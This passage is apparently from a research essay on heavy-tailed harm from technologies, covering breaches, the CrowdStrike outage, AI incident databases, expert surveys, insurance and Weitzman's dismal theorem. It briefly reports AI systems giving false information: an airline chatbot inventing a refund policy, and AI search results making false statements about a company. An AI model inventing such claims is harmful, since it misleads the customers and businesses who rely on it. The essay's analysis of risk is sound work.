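They also left out epidemics that ended because of vaccines or effective treatments, and everything after 1945. Their alpha therefore describes diseases that modern medicine did little to stop. They assume the same distribution still applies today, but let the frequency of epidemics change, since it varied ninefold over the period. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once in 91 years at the frequency around 1918, and about once in 400 years at the frequency from 2000 to 2019.

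### Shared components

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a computer failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have one each year, and the chance that 50 or more do is less than one in 10^18. If the companies all run the same program, and that program has a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still ten failures a year, but they occur all at once, with all 1,000 companies affected in about one year out of 100.

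On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. Henderson and colleagues use a loss estimate of $1.7 billion, while the insurance firm Parametrix put the losses of America's 500 largest companies alone at $5.4 billion.

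The damage was wide because many organisations had bought the same product, and the failure didn't need to spread from one customer to another. The number of computers running the product limited the damage. A single shared program therefore doesn't produce a heavy tail by itself. A heavy tail requires many programs with very unequal numbers of users, so that most failures affect a few organisations and a few affect millions.

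A single database breach can similarly expose everyone whose details a company stores. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data from 2000 to 2008. Among breaches of more than about 70,000 records, the number of records lost followed a power law with an alpha of 0.7. They attribute this partly to the sizes of organisations, which follow a power law with an alpha of about 1. The largest breaches grew as organisation size to the power of 1.3. If every breach were as large as its victim's size allowed, alpha would be 1/1.3, or 0.77, close to the observed 0.7. They infer that once attackers have got in, taking a million records is not much harder than taking a few.

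*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) found that the size of breaches and the number of breaches each grow with company size to a power of about 0.6. If company sizes have an alpha of 1, these effects give breach sizes an alpha of about 0.67, so the explanation doesn't depend on the figure of 1.3. However, *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found no significant relation between the number of students at American universities and the size of their breaches.

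### The severity of breaches and cyber losses

Edwards and his coauthors fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to 2015, and only the lognormal passed their test. They say Maillart and Sornette's power law is indistinguishable from the tail of this lognormal. But the lognormal fits imperfectly above a million records, the range that matters most for extrapolation.

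Multiplying random factors can produce either a lognormal distribution or a power law. If a company's size is the product of many random growth factors, its logarithm is a sum, which tends towards a bell curve, so the size is lognormal. If the multiplication can stop at any step, as in a cascade, the result is a power law. Edwards's group suggests that companies grow in the first way and that breach sizes follow company sizes.

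Wheatley and colleagues analysed 619 breaches from 2007 to 2015 that each lost more than 50,000 records. Breaches above that size were less than 10% of the total but accounted for 99% of the lost records. The tail exponent, alpha, fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period, so the tail got heavier. They found a maximum breach size of about 200 million records and expected it to rise by half within five years.

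That ceiling turned out to be far too low. Yahoo had lost data on nearly three billion accounts in 2013, though it didn't disclose the full number until 2017. The statistical evidence for a ceiling had been very strong (p about 10^−7), but no one could infer from the data how large an undisclosed breach might be. The number of accounts that the largest companies held would have been a better guide.

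The number of records lost in a breach is also a poor measure of its financial cost. Edwards and his coauthors compare a flat cost of $201 per record with a formula in which cost grows as the number of records to the power of 0.76. For a breach of 80 million records, the size of the 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem, the flat rate gives $16 billion and the formula gives about $2.1 billion. Under the formula, an alpha of 0.7 for records would become 0.92 for money. Even that conversion may be too simple, because *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found no distinct pattern linking the size of a loss to the number of records affected.

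Actuaries have therefore studied financial losses directly. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, Eling and Wirfs (2019) separate "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones and fit a different curve to losses above a threshold. In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) used three large databases and found that, in most cases, the tails were heavy enough to make the mean infinite. They also found that the frequency of malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades, but losses per incident had not become significantly larger overall.

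One of their databases comes from the data company Advisen. Cyentia's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), which also uses Advisen's data, reports that losses from cyber incidents fit a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean. The disagreement probably comes partly from the methods. Eling's group used two estimators, and one of them, Hill's, assumes a power law and so can't return a lighter tail, as Corral points out for epidemics. Data on financial losses are also sparse, with a known loss for only 5,789 of the 111,253 incidents in the Advisen database. The evidence is good for a heavy tail but much weaker for an infinite mean.

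### What makes a tail lighter

Physical containment works by capping the total damage or by making each further failure do less damage than the last. In the cascade model, bringing k below 1 removes the heavy tail, even if each failure still has a 95% chance of triggering another. Something that can be copied is much harder to contain, because a copy outside the barrier does as much harm as the original.

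Separating systems keeps one failure from reaching everyone. A hurricane in Florida has little effect in California, but Henderson and colleagues doubt that the same is true of cyberattacks. Dividing customers equally among ten independent suppliers would cut the largest failure by nine tenths, but failures would be ten times as common, so the average number of affected customers wouldn't change. Separation still helps if a large failure is disproportionately bad. For example, a hospital can send its patients to another nearby only if that one is still working.

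Slow spread gives people time to respond. By the formula for epidemic growth, halving either the growth rate or the time before someone stops the spread doubles alpha. Marani and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that without countermeasures COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. In the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, companies that heard about the first victims switched off their computers before the infection reached them. CrowdStrike's customers had no warning, because the update reached them all at almost the same time. CrowdStrike now sends out such updates in stages, so that it can catch a fault while few computers have it.

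A response also has to be strong enough to keep R clearly below 1. If people relax as soon as cases start to fall, R stays close to 1, where Corral's model gives the widest range of outbreak sizes. Keeping R at 0.9 makes an outbreak of 1,000 cases about 2,500 times less likely than at an R of 1.

Learning from small accidents helps most when it teaches people how to stop a failure from growing. In the cascade with q at 0.95 and k at 1.10, one initial failure in 470 leads to a million times the initial damage. Preventing 70% of initial failures reduces the rate of such disasters to about one for every 1,600 failures that would otherwise have happened, and leaves alpha unchanged. Lowering q to 0.90 instead reduces the rate to one in 310,000 and doubles alpha to 1.1. Nuclear operators seem to have improved mainly at preventing initial failures, since accidents became rarer but the tail did not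 get lighter.

Learning is less effective against opponents who learn too. Eling and colleagues found that the tail for malicious incidents had become heavier, while the tail for accidents and negligence had stayed the same or become lighter. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in either kind of breach, and suggest that attackers and defenders may have improved at about the same pace.

### A checklist for a new technology

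Some of these features are visible in a technology's design, such as how many users share a component. Others, such as the chance that one failure leads to another, have to be estimated from tests and near misses. One firm physical limit can outweigh several warning signs, so the features don't simply add up. For example, the number of seats on an airliner limits how many people can die on board.

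| Question | Heavier tail | Lighter tail |
|---|---|---|
| How does a failure develop? | It often triggers others that do more damage | It usually stops, or each further failure does less damage |
| Can the harm reproduce? | Each case causes about one more, or more than one | Each case causes well under one more |
| What do users share? | A few components or suppliers serve most users | Users depend on many independent ones |
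| What limits the largest event? | Nothing short of the whole population or economy | A physical limit known in advance |
| Do barriers hold when something fails? | One cause can defeat several at once | They fail independently |
| How fast does harm spread? | Faster than people can detect and stop it | Slowly enough for a response to work |
| What do small accidents teach? | Little, because large ones have other causes or attackers adapt | How to stop a failure from growing |

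## Whether the evidence carries over to general-purpose technologies and to AI

The checklist is useful only to someone who knows how a technology fails. Another argument relies only on the record of past technologies. Its conclusion may well be true, but each step is less certain than it sounds. The argument is that harm from past technologies is heavy-tailed, AI is a technology of the same kind, and the distribution of harm has the same shape for new technologies of a kind as for old ones, so harm from AI will be heavy-tailed too.

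Past harms are heavy-tailed for some technologies and on some measures. The costs of nuclear accidents and the numbers of records lost in data breaches are heavy-tailed, but deaths on board an aircraft can't exceed the number of seats. Heavy tails are probably less common among technologies in general than among those with published fits. Researchers compile registers of nuclear accidents and data breaches because both have produced disasters, and few would do the same for refrigerators.

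Those fits also describe single events. Nobody can make a similar fit to the lifetime harm of whole technologies, because the 2005 list of general-purpose technologies has only 24 entries and their harms overlap. A road death, for example, could be counted under either the internal combustion engine or the motor vehicle, which are separate entries. Most of the 24 are also still in use, so their greatest harms may not have happened yet.

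### Which class AI belongs to

AI is software, so its failures might resemble cyber incidents. People can use it to attack each other, so its harms might also resemble those of wars or terrorism. A few companies run it in complex facilities that they don't fully understand, so the early nuclear industry is another possible comparison. The fits from earlier sections differ widely across these classes.

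| If AI events resemble | Alpha | Chance that an event above the cut-off is at least 1,000 times the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars (battle deaths) | 0.53 | 1 in 39 |
| Nuclear accidents since 1980 (cost) | 0.55 | 1 in 45 |
| Cyber incidents with several victims (organisations hit) | 0.74 | 1 in 170 |
| Terrorist attacks (deaths) | 1.38 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Air crashes (deaths on board) | None, because of the ceiling | Effectively zero |

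The comparison is rough because the units differ, but even without aviation, the choice of reference class changes the answer by a factor of about 350. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This advice is not much help for AI, because the narrow class (harm from advanced AI) has poor statistics, and it is disputed whether the classes with better statistics resemble AI.

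One reason to expect a heavy tail from a general-purpose technology is that its uses can carry very different risks, and a record that pools them can look heavy-tailed even if no single use is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision), compares agents to electricity in scope but stresses that their risks vary enormously by use.

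Suppose AI has six kinds of use, and losses in each have an exponential tail. The average loss is $10,000 in the mildest kind and rises tenfold with each kind, up to $1 billion, while incidents become ten times rarer. The pooled losses then roughly follow a power law with an alpha of 1 from about $10,000 to about $1 billion. Above that, their frequency falls exponentially, so a $100 billion loss would practically never happen, whereas someone who extended the power law would expect one for every hundred losses of $1 billion.

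So a heavy-tailed record is close to what we should expect from a general-purpose technology, and we can infer little from it about losses beyond those of the most dangerous use. This example is only partly reassuring, though, because the list of uses can grow. A seventh kind of use, with losses averaging $10 billion, might become possible only when AI models pass some threshold of ability, and until then it would not appear in the record. A model of losses that includes such a threshold assumes its tail rather than measuring it, because it can produce almost any tail depending on where the threshold is set and how much harm lies beyond it.

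Borrowing a distribution from a similar risk has the same weakness. Trout and colleagues, for example, suggest that if AI catastrophes are anything like cyber catastrophes, plausible scenarios could cost North America and Europe trillions of dollars in output over five years. That may be right, but the estimate depends entirely on the two kinds of catastrophe being alike.

The mechanisms are better evidence for a heavy tail in AI than the analogy is. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of businesses at once. That makes a heavy tail quite plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate the tail exponent (alpha) or an upper limit on the impacts, and the arguments for special treatment mostly depend on those.

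### Harm without a disaster

For most of the twentieth century, oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. The best-known accident in the additive's history killed five workers at a New Jersey refinery in October 1924. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, and the United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. A register of accidents would include the five refinery deaths but almost none of the premature deaths caused by ordinary use of the fuel.

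Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, and the total is steady. In the United States, the yearly toll stayed between about 32,000 and 43,000 from 2010 to 2023. At the worldwide rate, crashes kill as many people in 14 years as died in battle in the Second World War. Fine-particle air pollution kills seven million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, and so reaches the same number of deaths in less than two and a half years. Some of those deaths, though, come from wood and dung fires, which most people would not call a technology.

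Steady harm can still be poorly understood. Public health experts warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, but researchers didn't produce good evidence of what ordinary exposure did to children until the 1970s. A sensible forecast made in 1930 would have had a heavy tail, covering a huge range of possible death tolls, even though no great accident was coming and the severity of individual events hardly mattered.

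AI could do most of its harm gradually and diffusely, for instance by reducing wages or making it harder to know what is true. A study of incident sizes would then miss the main effect, however good the data. Diffuse harm also calls for different remedies, because containment and emergency shutdown do nothing about a product that works as intended and harms people slowly.

### What AI incident databases contain

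The two best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, with about 5,000 reports, and AIAAIC, with more than 4,500. Both rely heavily on press coverage and on volunteers who submit or edit entries. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combined them with much larger news archives, including 674 million articles from 2022 to 2025 and about three million negative Chinese news stories about AI.

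A keyword filter first picks out articles about AI from the open archives. A language model then checks whether each one describes an actual incident. To qualify, an article must name a main actor, a type of incident and an AI system, and give a time or a place. Finally, another program groups articles that seem to describe the same incident.

These rules are sensible for matching news reports, but they exclude diffuse harm almost by definition. An article reporting that a fuel additive was lowering children's intelligence across a whole country would not have described a specific incident. Zhang and colleagues classify such articles separately, as "discussion-level" reports.

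The dataset records severity as a category, so estimating alpha would require separately finding the deaths or dollar losses behind each incident. This would be hard, since even for the highly public CrowdStrike outage, loss estimates range from $1.7 billion to the tens of billions that Trout and colleagues give for American losses alone. The estimate of alpha would also depend on how the program groups articles, just as it depends on whether war deaths are grouped by battle or by war.

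It is unclear whether reporting biases make a tail look heavier or lighter than it is. Journalists ignore most small failures, which makes it look heavier, but companies have good reasons to hide expensive failures inside their own systems, which would make it look lighter. Zhang and colleagues also note that many tools for evaluating AI safety work much better in English than in other languages. Researchers could at least check cyber losses against insurance claims and compulsory breach notices, but there is much less of either for AI.

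### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Trout and colleagues tried to measure AI incidents relative to use, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic of matters such as banned accounts. Their usage index averages users, messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

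The ratio still falls, by between 69% and 89%, when any single series is removed. When two are removed, it falls in 35 of 36 cases. In the other case it rises sharply, mainly because the company disclosures have almost no data for 2023.

Leaving out series one by one doesn't correct a bias that most of them share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press increasingly ignores AI failures as they become routine, which would make reported incidents per use fall even if the true rate hadn't changed. Their only comparison within one company shows a much smaller drop. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, a drop of about 12% per message. This comparison may understate the fall, because a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them. Incidents per use have probably fallen, but the 80% figure is too uncertain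 to rely on.

They also claim that the worst losses are growing. Their first example is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022, which cost the airline about 800 Canadian dollars. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Lawsuits over deaths followed, and Trout and colleagues expect that some could settle for tens of millions each.

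A few striking cases can't show that a tail is getting heavier, because the largest loss should rise anyway when incidents become more common. By the earlier rule that the largest of N draws grows like N^(1/alpha), a 3.8-fold rise in incidents raises the typical record 3.8-fold if alpha is 1 and nearly sevenfold if alpha is 0.7, even if the technology doesn't change. The apparent trend also depends on which early incidents are counted. In 2021 the American property company Zillow closed a house-buying business that relied on a pricing algorithm, and wrote off roughly half a billion dollars. If that counts as an AI incident, the series starts much higher.

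The possibility still matters because a modest change in the tail could cancel out the fall in frequency. Suppose losses follow a power law between $10,000 and $100 billion. If alpha drops from 1.2 to 0.9, the average loss per incident rises about 6.3-fold. Even if incidents per use fell by 80%, expected harm per use would then rise by about a quarter. A researcher would need about 100 incidents with known losses from each period to detect that drop in alpha at two standard errors.

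By the time anyone has collected data on losses from AI, the data may describe a different technology. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task coding agents can complete without help doubles about every four months, which is a factor of 64 in two years. The largest possible loss may change too. After the browser maker Mozilla began using Anthropic's Mythos model, it shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Mozilla found these flaws first, but an attacker with the same model could have found them too.

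### What 272 experts expect

With so little data, the alternative is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 over three rounds, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

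If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the average expert gives 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance is 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive races between developers. Both risks have an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, so ranking them by average severity would hide the difference in their tails, though the margins of error overlap. With what Saeri and colleagues call pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe stays above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

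These numbers are less alarming than they first appear, because the financial threshold of $100 billion is low. It is smaller than the loss from Fukushima. At $6 million per death, the value used in the nuclear data, a million deaths would come to $6 trillion, or 60 times the financial threshold for the same category. Two of the five risks that stay above 10% (environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment) could pass $100 billion through millions of small losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that different experts may have had different routes to catastrophe in mind.

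The 24 answers also can't simply be combined, because the risks overlap. AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each were 10% likely, but only 21.5% if every catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities.

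The survey can't show the shape of the tail either, because its top category has no upper limit. If the 21.5% referred only to deaths, the chance of a billion deaths would be 0.7% if alpha were 0.5 above a million deaths, and one in 4.7 million if alpha were 2. The same survey answers are consistent with both values. An average of 10% could also mean that everyone answered 10%, or that a tenth of the panel answered 100% and the rest answered 0%.

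Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The estimates also depend a good deal on who is asked. In a forecasting tournament they cite, specialists gave a median chance of roughly 3% that AI causes human extinction this century, while forecasters chosen for their record on other questions gave a median of 0.38%. Such surveys are still useful because the experts know things about the technology that no loss record contains, but their answers are forecasts, not records of accidents.

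### Pricing events that have never happened

American insurers already estimate losses from hypothetical disasters. In 2024 the government's terrorism insurance programme required each insurer to calculate what it would owe if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the wind direction and the neighbourhoods downwind.

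In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing this routinely for AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. For a new drug, regulators mostly know what could go wrong, such as liver damage, and need only find out how often it does. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the list of what could go wrong with AI is incomplete, and that nobody can assign a probability to an event that isn't on it.

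One team would write detailed scenarios, which moves events from the unimagined class to the imagined one. A second team of underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, would then estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the cycle would start again. Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to stay independent so that people don't assess scenarios they wrote themselves.

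In the simplest version of their model, events happen at random at a constant average rate and each causes a random loss, so the expected loss per year is the rate times the average loss. Suppose recorded AI incidents cost $20 million a year. The writers add three scenarios, costing $5 billion, $50 billion and $500 billion, and the underwriters give them yearly chances of 1 in 200, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. Each scenario adds $25 million to the expected yearly loss, bringing the total to $95 million.

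The best argument for the method is that an estimate from recorded incidents alone implicitly gives all three scenarios a probability of zero, which is surely wrong. Its weakness is that the rarest scenario's contribution to the total depends on the probability that is hardest to check. If the true chance of the $500 billion loss is 1 in 2,000, the total is $320 million instead of $95 million, and an underwriter could not learn from experience which chance is right. The three probabilities in the example also follow a power law with an alpha of 1, but the tail comes from the underwriters' judgement, because any 1-in-N guesses that fall tenfold each time the loss rises tenfold will follow that law.

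Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency, because a scenario is easier to judge implausible when every step is spelled out. That may be true of professionals working independently, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that adding detail often makes a story seem more likely, even though it can only make it less likely.

Prices would also go out of date quickly. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. An underwriter who had relied on that result would need to repeat the exercise with today's much more capable models. Even perfect pricing would give only a lower bound, because the total leaves out events that nobody has imagined, however often the cycle runs.

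### Whether insurers can pool the losses

Insurers have money at stake, so their behaviour is a useful check on this evidence. Their business depends on pooling, which makes the average loss per customer more predictable as customers are added, unless the tail of the losses is heavy enough that adding customers makes the average less predictable.

Suppose each of 100 firms has one loss a year of at least $1 million, independently of the others, and the losses follow a power law. If alpha is 3, a firm on its own needs about $4.6 million to cover its loss in 99 years out of 100, while firms in a pool need only about $1.7 million each. If alpha is 0.7, pooling raises the amount each firm needs about sevenfold, from about $720 million to about $5.2 billion, because as the pool grows, its largest loss grows faster than the number of firms sharing it.

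A ceiling on losses makes pooling work again once the pool is large enough that losses near the ceiling occur regularly. With an alpha of 0.7 and a ceiling of $1 trillion, that would take tens of thousands of firms. Insurers can solve the problem more simply by capping what they pay. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer's loss is bounded whatever alpha is, and the customer bears any loss above that amount.

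Capping each claim doesn't protect an insurer when one failure causes many claims. If 1,000 customers with that cap all depend on one AI model and it fails, the insurer could owe $10 billion at once, even though no claim exceeds $10 million. So insurers may avoid a risk because its mean loss is infinite, because many losses could occur together, or because they don't know the odds.

For AI, their stated reasons are mostly the last two. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers lack the capacity to cover model developers and can't afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (quoted by Asianet Newsable, relaying a *Financial Times* report). EconoFact points to the lack of reliable incident data. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also points to a lack of reliable data on how often losses happen and how large they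 are, and recommends a federal incident database before anything else.

Many insurers now exclude AI from their ordinary policies, and Trout and colleagues cite approvals for Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb to do so. But as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. The premiums on those policies therefore contain almost no information about the tail, and the coverage isn't evidence that insurers judged AI to be safe.

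The exclusions may be temporary. Semafor compares them to the early years of cyber insurance, when a lack of history led to massive losses and insurers adapted by raising premiums, narrowing coverage and building better models. Trout and colleagues think that policies covering billions of dollars of AI losses are achievable by 2030, but they expect virtually no private coverage for catastrophes above about $50 billion.

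They also cite nuclear power as an encouraging precedent, saying that insurers priced it remarkably accurately as early as the 1970s. This is consistent with the loss record because the insurers' coverage was capped. In the United States, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of losses from a nuclear accident, the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Fukushima cost more than 300 times that first layer. To price the first layer well, insurers need a good estimate of how often accidents happen but almost no knowledge of how bad they can get. CSIS recommends preparing a similar arrangement for AI and holding it in reserve.

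The leading developers already have less insurance than they might need. OpenAI has obtained up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, according to unnamed sources in a report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) directs investors to a long list of risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company's present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

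Companies put such warnings in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over risks it leaves out, so the passage isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The filing also shows that insurance can fall short without an accident or extreme event. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright lawsuit over books (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In a catastrophe, losses above the policy limits would fall first on Anthropic's shareholders and then, once the company could no longer pay, on the victims or the government.

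## Cost-benefit analysis when rare events dominate the average

An insurer can limit what it pays, but a government deciding how tightly to regulate a technology has to count the whole loss. It usually does so with cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with the expected harm it prevents. In the running example, where events kill at least 10 people each and alpha is 0.7, the expected toll depends mainly on the ceiling on deaths per event. It is about 15,600 deaths per event with a ceiling of eight billion and about 1,030 with a ceiling of one million, counting any event that would exceed the ceiling as one that just reaches it. Suppose a safety rule costs $20 billion a year and prevents one such event a year. At $6 million per death, the value used in the nuclear loss data, the rule prevents about $6 billion of harm a year under the lower ceiling, which is less than it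 costs, but about $94 billion under the higher one.

| Distribution of deaths per event | Expected toll, ceiling of 1 million | Expected toll, ceiling of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, alpha 0.7 | 1,030 | 15,600 |
| Power law, alpha 1 | 125 | 215 |
| Power law, alpha 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Lognormal (upper half, median 10) | 97 | 97 |

A fifth of events kill 100 or more people under both the lognormal in the table and the first power law, but the ceiling makes no difference to the lognormal's average.

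Past events are unlikely to show which ceiling is right. Even if the ceiling is eight billion, a record of 1,000 events has a 73% chance of including none that killed a million people. Yet under that ceiling, about 93% of the expected toll comes from deaths beyond the first million in an event. This uncertainty doesn't justify using the lower figure, because someone who gives the higher ceiling a 10% chance of being right should expect about 2,500 deaths per event.

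### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that for some risks the expected loss has no finite value, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The theorem measures harm by lost consumption. Consumption today is set at 1, and consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, is an unknown number C. Because an extra dollar matters more to poor people than to rich ones, economists convert consumption into welfare with a utility function. Weitzman uses a standard one:

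U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Marginal utility, the welfare gained from one extra unit of consumption, is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η is the degree of risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to 1% of today's level.

Weitzman asks how much consumption we should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. The answer, apart from a discount for the delay, is the expected value of C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η measures risk aversion. If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation we know, very low consumption is so improbable that this expected value is finite.

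But if we have to estimate the standard deviation from n observations, we have to average over all the bell curves consistent with those observations, and the result has a power-law tail. (The same thing happened to the forecaster who didn't know how steeply an exponential tail falls.) Weitzman gives the density exponent as n + k, where k represents what we knew beforehand, so alpha is n + k − 1. More observations make the tail lighter, but it remains a power law for any finite n.

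As the logarithm of consumption falls, the probability of consumption that low declines as a power law, while marginal utility grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline, so expected marginal utility is infinite, and society should be willing to pay an unlimited price for the first unit of guaranteed future consumption.

Weitzman assumes that consumption can't fall below a floor, which makes the answer finite, because he doesn't take the infinity literally. He derives the floor from how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own end. The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if the society values its survival at 100 times its yearly consumption, roughly the ratio that studies of individuals suggest for one life, and about 0.1% if it values its survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption. Strictly stated, the theorem is that the price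 grows without limit as this valuation rises, whatever n is.

This matters when there are few observations. Suppose, for example, that the observed growth of log consumption averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, η is 2 and k is 1. With three observations, the price is about 2.7 if the floor is 1% and about 37 if the floor is 0.1%. With thirty observations, it is about 1.1 under either floor. Without a floor, the price is infinite in both cases, but with thirty observations the infinity comes from consumption levels below about a five-millionth of today's, on which nobody could live.

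So the theorem matters in practice only when relevant knowledge is scarce, as Weitzman accepts. He thinks it applies poorly to large asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions, but he thinks we have very little relevant knowledge about climate change. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he points out that carbon dioxide stayed between roughly 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years before the industrial era and had since reached 385. We are in a similar position with a technology that has no close precedent, though engineers may know of physical limits that a statistical record would not reveal.

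### Whether the tail is heavy enough

William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, disputes that the tail is as heavy as the theorem requires. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he notes that the theorem applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption itself follows a power law as it falls, a heavy tail isn't enough to make the price infinite. If the chance that consumption shrinks by more than a factor of x is proportional to x^(−alpha), the price is finite whenever alpha is greater than η.

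To estimate alpha, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of more than 50% occurred in 1.1% of the periods. Alpha was about 4.2 for all falls above roughly 15%, and about 2.4 for the most extreme falls, with a standard error of 0.75. Nordhaus concludes that the tail isn't heavy enough to make the price infinite, because with an alpha of 3 that would require η to be at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show.

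The margin is smaller than that. The threshold of 4 applies to a density exponent, but Nordhaus reads the slope from a graph of a survival function, so the threshold should be 3. With an alpha of 2.4, an η of 2.5 would be enough, and economists commonly use values between 1.5 and 4. The ten-year periods also overlap, so the true margin of error is larger than the stated one, as Nordhaus says. And a country in collapse can trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which the whole world could not do. The data are good evidence that ordinary economic disasters don't produce infinite prices, but they provide little evidence about global disasters.

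Nordhaus also estimates, from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C, a ceiling that would remove the infinity. Weitzman replies that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the loss of welfare, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. Almost any formula can be made to fit the damage from mild warming, but at 10°C Nordhaus's model predicts a 19% loss of consumption, while a simple formula in a paper by Robert Pindyck predicts 91%. Weitzman's argument is stronger, because knowing the ceiling on a physical cause helps only if we also know how the cause turns into harm.

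### What an infinite price means for policy

*Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (Horowitz and Lange, 2014) shows that the best amount to spend on protection is finite in the situations where Weitzman's measure applies. An infinite price for the first unit of protection therefore doesn't mean that society should spend everything it has.

Suppose future consumption will be 1 with 99% probability and zero with 1% probability, and society can store some of today's consumption for later. With η at 2, storing even a tiny amount has infinite value, because it might be all that anyone has. But once something is stored, storing more has only finite value, and the best amount to store is about 13% of today's consumption. If the chance of zero is 0.1%, the best amount is about 6%.

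This example depends on a perfectly safe store. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, objects that no such store exists for climate change, since catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. Millner therefore lets spending change the odds instead of guaranteeing a reserve. Suppose that extreme warming has a power-law tail and that consumption falls as the warming raised to the power d. The value of a policy is then finite only if

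alpha > d × (η − 1)

where alpha is the exponent for warming under that policy (Millner's density exponent minus 1). One climate model implies an alpha of 1. With Nordhaus's d of 2, the value is finite only if η is below 1.5. With the steeper damage that Weitzman prefers, where d is about 6.7, η has to be below 1.15. If spending makes the tail light enough, society should spend at least that much. If no amount of spending does, the calculation has no finite answer.

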